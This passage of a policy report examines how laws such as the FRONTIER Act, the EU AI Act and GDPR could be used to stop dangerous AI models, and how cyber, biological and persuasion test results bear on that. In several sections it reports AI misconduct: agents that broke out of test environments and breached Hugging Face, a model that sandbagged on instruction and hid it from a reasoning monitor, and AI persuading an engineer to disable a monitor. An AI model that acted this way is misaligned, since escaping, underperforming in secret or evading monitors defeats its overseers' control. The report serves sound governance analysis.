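Oddly, the article requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern for mitigation, a fairly modest measure, but sets no condition of its own for withdrawal, which is much more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model whenever it thought this necessary and appropriate, perhaps even over missing paperwork. Christoph reads the article more cautiously, as a power that depends on non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, with withdrawal for the most extreme cases. EU courts would probably agree, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate to their purpose. But a company still couldn't tell from the article what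 might get its model withdrawn.

The process also gives a company chances to avoid having its model withdrawn. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests anything. If the company offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. As a result, officials may use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate safeguards and seldom withdraw a model.

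#### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

A definition this general is hard for a developer to apply, so the EU also has a more detailed document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission describes it on its website as a "voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

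The Code's safety chapter combines a list with a catch-all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four "specified" risks. Three also appear in the American lists: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which roughly means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. It is not a pathway in the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 or either of Anthropic's versions.

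The developer must then look for other risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the developer lists risks based on the broad types of harm in the definition, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then estimates the likelihood and severity, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is.

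For the AI-research model, this duty could matter more than the Commission's power to withdraw. The developer could not ignore the model's ability to build its own successors just because none of the four named risks fits it exactly. It would have to consider whether that ability creates a risk to public safety or to society, and record the answer. A company could do this half-heartedly, and the Commission would then have to find the weakness in the company's own assessment.

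The Commission can act on any systemic risk under the Act, not just the four specified risks, even if no developer has thought of it. In practice the Code probably gives signatories some protection, since a company that has followed it carefully can say that the Commission accepted the method.

#### Has the Commission used the power?

The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, but no use of Article 93 was public by early December. It has sent formal requests for information, the first on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published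 summaries of their training data.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents then prompted discussion of the stronger powers. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

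An open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups urged the Commission to use all its powers, up to removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

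The breadth of the ground may not help the Commission in these cases, because a court will look first at whether the law covers the activity. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the exemption covers the companies' tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest a way around the exemption, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly excludes incidents during structured testing.

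Four months is too short to judge the power. Christoph also points out that the team responsible for the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. An agency with few staff may hesitate to begin a withdrawal that a large company will fight for years.

### Broad words that lead only to testing

In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the Senate. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The testers would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers:

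- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organisation or other adversary of the US government turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
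- an attempt at any of these.

This is much broader than the definition in the FRONTIER Act, because it has no severity floor and some of its items are extremely wide. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200 meets the definition. The bill mentions harm to humanity only in the last of seven alternatives. The item on civil liberties seems too narrow, because the word "and" would require damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once. The sponsors probably meant "or". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Blumenthal on scrutinising models for "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

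These words would cover almost any model, but they are not grounds for blocking one. Section 4 prohibits deployment unless the developer participates in the programme and hands over materials on request, such as code, training data and model weights. The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation. After testing, the developer receives a formal report, and the programme develops "recommended containment protocols" for the risks it has found. The section does not require the model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a terrible report.

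Biometric Update calls the scheme "pre-market approvals", which claims more than the bill's text supports. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) more accurately says that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight but amounts to a de facto regulatory scheme. Its author also expected the programme to turn into active regulation. The bill prepares for that by requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

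The bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test, which leaves some room for delay. A Secretary who disliked a model could say that its developer has not participated until testing is complete, then keep asking for more materials. The developer would reply that it had done everything the bill required and that the government cannot use its own slowness as a ground for a ban. That reply seems right, but with fines of $1 million a day, many companies would rather wait than make that argument in court. The Secretary would have a much harder time arguing that participating includes following the containment protocols, because the bill calls them "recommended".

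The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The developer of the AI-research model could therefore use it internally without breaking the deployment ban, although the separate duty to participate would still apply.

### Laws with another purpose

A government can also stop an AI service with a law that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Italy did so at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, produced false information about real individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way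 for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek. The authority had asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer wholly insufficient.

Both orders relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The regulation covers almost any company that handles such data, so it can reach nearly every chatbot, whatever its size. But it allows action only on data-protection grounds, so the Garante could not have used it against a model merely because the model was good at designing pathogens. The orders concerned the companies' handling of data, so they did not remove the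 DeepSeek weights that people had already downloaded and could run themselves. Anyone who uses a law written for another purpose to stop a dangerous model has to find a fault the law covers, and correcting that fault ends the case even if the danger remains. The export controls used against Anthropic in June also came from such a law.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply specifically to AI but take most of their grounds from older law on internet content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines social stability, among other prohibitions. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities.

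A technical standard from early 2024 turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000, and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

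This closed list is less exact than its numbered risks and pass marks make it look, because somebody still has to decide whether a particular answer harms the country's image. Two assessors could mark the same 1,000 answers and disagree about whether the model had reached 90%. The tests also deal mainly with what a service tells the public, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker. The measures do not apply to research that offers no service to the public in China.

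### From least to most discretion

These texts can be ranked, from least to most, by how much freedom they give an official to stop a model, which is different from how broadly they are worded. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has some of the broadest wording but gives the least freedom, because its testers cannot stop a cooperative developer. SB 1047 is second because it would have left the decision to a judge and required any unlisted harm to be comparable in severity to the listed ones. Data protection law is third because the authority can act by itself, but only over a fault in how personal data is handled, though it could reasonably swap places with SB 1047. The AI Act is fourth because it gives the Commission a wider choice of reasons, with an evaluation and review by EU courts as checks. China's content rules give the most freedom because their terms are the vaguest and a company has little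 prospect of defeating the regulator in court.

| Text | What has to be shown to stop a model | Who decides | Could it stop the AI-research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer did not participate or withheld materials | Not specified; the Energy Department runs the tests | No, if the developer cooperates |
| SB 1047's residual clause | Unreasonable risk of a grave harm as severe as the listed ones | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Only with a believable route to such a harm |
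| EU data protection law | Unlawful handling of personal data | The national authority, subject to appeal | Only over its use of personal data |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk or non-compliance, with withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission, subject to EU courts | Probably, after an evaluation |
| China's generative AI measures | Failure to meet broad content and security duties | The internet regulator | Unclear, since the tests mainly concern content |

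## Proving a cyber or biological risk from test results

Cyberattacks and biological weapons appear on almost every list of catastrophic AI risks, so an official rarely has to argue that the law covers them. The hard part is getting from a test result to the finding that the law requires. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who wanted to stop a model would have to answer six questions:

1. What did the model do in the test?
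2. Could it do the same against a real target, or in a real laboratory?
3. How much does it add to the tools that people already have?
4. How much of that help gets past the developer's safeguards?
5. How likely is it, then, that one incident causes harm above the bill's severity floor?
6. Is that risk "foreseeable and material" and, for an emergency order, "imminent"?

A test directly answers only the first question. The rest need judgment, even though the ground comes from a closed list.

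### A simulated attack on a company network

"The Last Ones", a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

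Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below about 7%, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. With a range this wide, an official couldn't tell whether the attack usually works or usually fails.

Ten failures would leave a lot of doubt too. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, testers would need 299 straight failures. Even a 1% rate could matter if attempts are easy to repeat. A criminal who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though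 a defender would probably notice long before the 300th.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The increase from the older version's 3 could be luck, since two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older version had never finished it, so the model probably did improve. If so, an official who relied on the first test would have been judging a weaker model than the one the company had by then.

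Both networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no staff trying to stop the attack and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That uncertainty matters under the FRONTIER Act because wrecking one small company rarely costs $1 billion, although an attack that spread through thousands of them might.

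The test could also understate the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

A developer's own risk levels look closer to a legal finding than a raw score does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for cyber, which roughly means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. The next level, Critical, applies if a model can do either of the following:

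- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had decided by 1 September that Astra was Critical.

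Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

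OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, without offering any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts discovered that this copy lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

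Irregular, an outside testing company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on the meaning of "hardened" and "many". A browser and an operating system are important targets, but two may not count as "many". OpenAI's decision still seems a sensible precaution, because an unsure company usually loses less by adding safeguards than by leaving them out. But a government that wants to keep a product off the market may have to persuade a judge, and the same evidence might not be enough.

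The Critical level also has no minimum amount of damage, so it cannot replace the severity floor in the FRONTIER Act. Because OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, it began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

### From safeguards to the chance of a disaster

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again. One harmful answer may also be of little use to someone who needs help with a long attack. OpenAI has other safeguards too, including classifiers (programs that look for dangerous requests and answers). An official would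 need to know how well the model's refusals and these safeguards work together against a persistent attacker.

The next step, estimating the chance of a disaster, is harder still. Suppose 100 groups seriously try to use a model for a major attack in one year. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards for long enough to attempt the attack, 10% of those break into an important target, and 2% of those break-ins cause more than $1 billion in damage. The expected number of disasters is 100 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance in a year.

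These percentages are invented, and an official's estimates might easily be wrong by a factor of three. The chance is about 1 in 2,700 if all three estimates are three times too high, and nearly 1 in 4 if all are three times too low. The official would also have to subtract the disasters that the same groups could have caused with other tools.

No cyber test supplies most of these numbers. OpenAI's planning scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. The company evidently thinks losses of that size are possible, but describing a scenario doesn't establish how likely it is.

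Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Two competent testers could therefore give an official different answers about the same model, and a closed list of risks would not help the official choose between them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biological risk is harder to test than cyber risk. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and check within hours or days whether it succeeded. Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so trials use harmless substitutes and compare people who have AI with people who don't.

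*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

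The main measure was whether people finished the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

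The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. They also did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

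In court, the developer would cite 5.2% against 6.6%, and the government would cite the pooled estimate and the progress on individual steps. The developer could add that a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. The government could reply that a determined attacker might learn to use AI better than the volunteers did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

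AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did even better, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. An official who saw only this study would think the danger much greater than one who saw only the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is closer to the legal question, because someone has to physically make a weapon before it can hurt anyone.

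There is little other hands-on evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce a small protein. It was far smaller than the trial by Hong and colleagues. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to be public, so the best experiment used models more than a year older than those an official would now be judging.

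The delay is partly unavoidable. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and helped run the large trial, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial itself. The June executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before release, about half the time the volunteers spent in the laboratory.

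Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the probability of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would raise a yearly chance of 0.5%, for example, to 1%. The doubling is the forecasters' opinion, and nobody can run an experiment to check it.

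### Anthropic's thresholds for biology

With so little direct evidence, developers rely on their own thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to create a new one.

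Anthropic treats its recent leading models as CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less sure that they fall outside CB-2. In June, it called this finding "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same result for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence for Mythos 5.1, found that the case rests mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts work with the model and people assess its ideas, judgment and technical guidance. These exercises may be the best method available, but they are hard for outsiders to repeat.

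The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old wording and not the new one. If a law borrowed a developer's threshold, the developer could change the legal ground for blocking a model by editing its own policy.

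CB-1 is the closer match to the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's weapons pathway doesn't require a new weapon and its severity threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. But Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 and sells models at that level with safeguards. If CB-1 were enough to justify a block, the government could already act against several products on the market. Otherwise, the case for a block depends on how well the safeguards work.

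Safeguards can also distort test results. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biology as a precaution. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%. But it refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model knows, since it may know answers it refuses to give, but a poor way to estimate the danger to the public, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

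### When another model already gives the same help

Suppose testers find that a new commercial model can help a novice with a dangerous pathogen, and that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, already gives the same help. The new model's developer could argue, as described earlier, that the FRONTIER Act's weapons pathway doesn't cover help that is already publicly available.

This argument is stronger for an open-weight model than for a chatbot. A company can withdraw a chatbot or improve its safeguards, but downloaded weights stay in circulation, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. If a court accepted the argument, one careless release could prevent the government from using the weapons pathway against any later model that gave the same help.

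The government could argue that the bill's exclusion for public information doesn't count other foundation models as sources. It could add that the phrase "not publicly available" would defeat its own purpose if read literally, because a model's help becomes publicly available the day the model is released. The developer could still argue that blocking its model would achieve very little, and that the model would not contribute "materially" to a harm that the open-weight model already makes possible.

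The developer's point is strong if the two models give the same help, but small differences can compound. If each of five successive models makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the last, a novice using the fifth is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as one was before the first (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). A court that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a material contribution.

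An official therefore has to know which comparison the law requires before ordering a test. The trial by Hong and colleagues barred its control group from using AI tools, so it measured uplift over non-AI sources, which is the comparison the exclusion suggests. If open-weight models count as publicly available, the control group should have had access to one, and the uplift would probably have been smaller.

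The exclusion has gaps. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences might not qualify, so a developer could count it as a public source. Someone could also copy a chatbot's dangerous answer onto a website. If the developer of a later model cited that website, a court would have to decide whether the source was the website or the chatbot.

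The bill lists releasing weights among the changes that can make a new risk assessment necessary. But it covers only models above the computing threshold, and a smaller open-weight model could still change what is publicly available. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, but only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. Developers can't do that once they have released a model's weights, so they need the evidence before release.

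### Models that recognise tests

A test is less useful if the model can recognise it and behave differently. OpenAI says this limits what its tests of Astra's behaviour can show. The company also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell. When OpenAI told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning missed most cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. These experiments show that Astra can underperform when told to, but they are not evidence that it does so unprompted.

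A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A working attack on the official version of a browser proves that the model can produce one. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to find a risk before issuing an emergency order, so an unexplained low score would in practice favour release.

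## New capabilities that a closed list may not cover

Even a convincing test result is no use to an official if the law does not cover the danger it reveals. A missing pathway is the obvious reason for a gap, but the severity floor and the timing of the harm can also put a danger out of reach. To justify an emergency order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an official has to answer yes to four questions:

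1. Does the danger come from something the text names, such as help with a biological weapon?
2. Could a single incident do enough harm to pass the severity floor?
3. Would the developer's model contribute materially to that harm?
4. Is the risk imminent?

According to press reports, Anthropic's October draft bill sets much the same test. Under the company's looser June framework, a finding of significant catastrophic risk in a listed category could be enough to block a model, provided the finding took safeguards into account.

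In the EU, a "systemic risk" must be specific to the most capable models, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the term also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the platform's data-processing software, letting them run their own code on one of its machines. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers'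 data.

Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the breach, released in August, describes several missed signs that the models were already breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

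The breach fits two of the FRONTIER Act's pathways, because it was a cyberattack that no human directed and the agents had left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. The models plainly contributed, since they carried out the attack themselves. But the known damage was far below $1 billion, and nobody was hurt. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that none of the year's other AI security incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage either.

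The government would have a better case if it argued from the further harm the agents could have caused. Many companies download models and software from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered one popular file, they might have reached thousands of other networks, and a court could well treat that as a single incident. OpenAI would answer that its agents had a weekend to do this and, as far as anyone has found, altered nothing public. That is some evidence of what these agents were trying to do, but only weak evidence of what the same models would do with another goal.

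The Secretary of Commerce could probably defend a provisional order on this argument. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, such an order needs only a "preliminary determination" and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis, and the Secretary would have to explain why a breach that did modest damage shows a material risk of a very damaging one. Anthropic's draft would raise the same difficulty before a federal judge. In the EU, cyberattacks and loss of control count as systemic risks with no minimum level of damage, so the main obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research.

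The drafters clearly meant the severity floor to exclude smaller incidents, but it also applies to limited restrictions. The July text lets the Secretary restrict a model for "particular purposes or uses" or only where specified safeguards are missing. An order could therefore forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet and restrict nothing else, which would suit this case much better than a block. Yet the Secretary needs the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for this restriction as for a complete shutdown.

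Criminal law is also a poor fit, because computer crimes usually require intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Compensation and compulsory incident reports look more useful. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, while Anthropic's framework would require one for a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. Under Anthropic's framework, this breach would probably not have required a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

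### Automated AI R&D

This report opened with the example of a model that could build a stronger successor with nobody checking the work. The best public measure of how close real systems are to this is an index, published by Anthropic in September, of how much of Anthropic's research and engineering Claude does. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

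Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so the opening example is still hypothetical. But AL5 is only one level above what Anthropic reports for a quarter of its research.

A person who supervises at AL4 may see little of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. Automated monitors check every action, and they blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or at least 21,000. The monitors also flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

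The FRONTIER Act does not list AI research as a pathway, so to block a model on that ground, the government would have to argue that the research could produce a successor that evades control and causes a disaster. The developer's use of "a frontier model" must contribute materially to the harm, and the harm must come from an incident in which "a frontier model" does something on the list. This wording leaves room for the argument because it doesn't require the two to be the same model. If a company used model A to build model B, and B escaped and wrecked a power grid, the use of A could be a material contribution.

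The case is weakest on evidence, because nobody can test B before it exists, and Khan observes that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed evaluation methods. Imminence is also a problem unless B is already in training and a court accepts that this makes the risk "impending". An official who had only A's test results would probably fail to justify a block.

Anthropic's framework lists automated R&D, so an evaluator would still have to find a significant risk of catastrophic harm but wouldn't need to show that the research itself kills anyone. Anthropic named this danger in June, so its absence from the October draft, as Reuters describes it, looks deliberate. The reports don't explain the omission. It may be due to the lack of agreed tests, or to the fact that the category would bear directly on how Anthropic itself works.

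A ban on release would be a poor remedy for unsupervised AI research by a model, because that research happens inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use would be well suited to this risk if the risk were a ground for an order. An order could stop the model from doing such research while leaving customers free to use it for everything else. It would also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs or weights. But if the first model only designed its successor and wrote the training code, and the training data came from elsewhere, the order would probably not cover the successor.

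The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If the danger is the speed of the whole field, blocking one company's model would do little to reduce it.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

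The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. Those limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were very bad at noticing which persuaders had given them false information.

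In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

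Suppose a campaign nonetheless uses such a model on 2 million voters in the last week before an election, when it hardly matters that the persuasive effect fades, and wins because of it. Political persuasion is not a pathway in the FRONTIER Act or in either of Anthropic's versions. Adding it would not be enough to cover this case, because the definitions also require deaths or property damage, and a stolen election, however serious, causes neither.

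Persuasion can still be a way to cause a harm that is on the list. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with its own objectives could influence the people who audit it. A model that persuaded an engineer to switch off a monitor would have evaded its developer's control, just as if it had hacked the monitor. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes theft by deception, if the model acts alone. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft leaves out AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act is nominally broader on fraud, but its single-incident test would exclude most of it.

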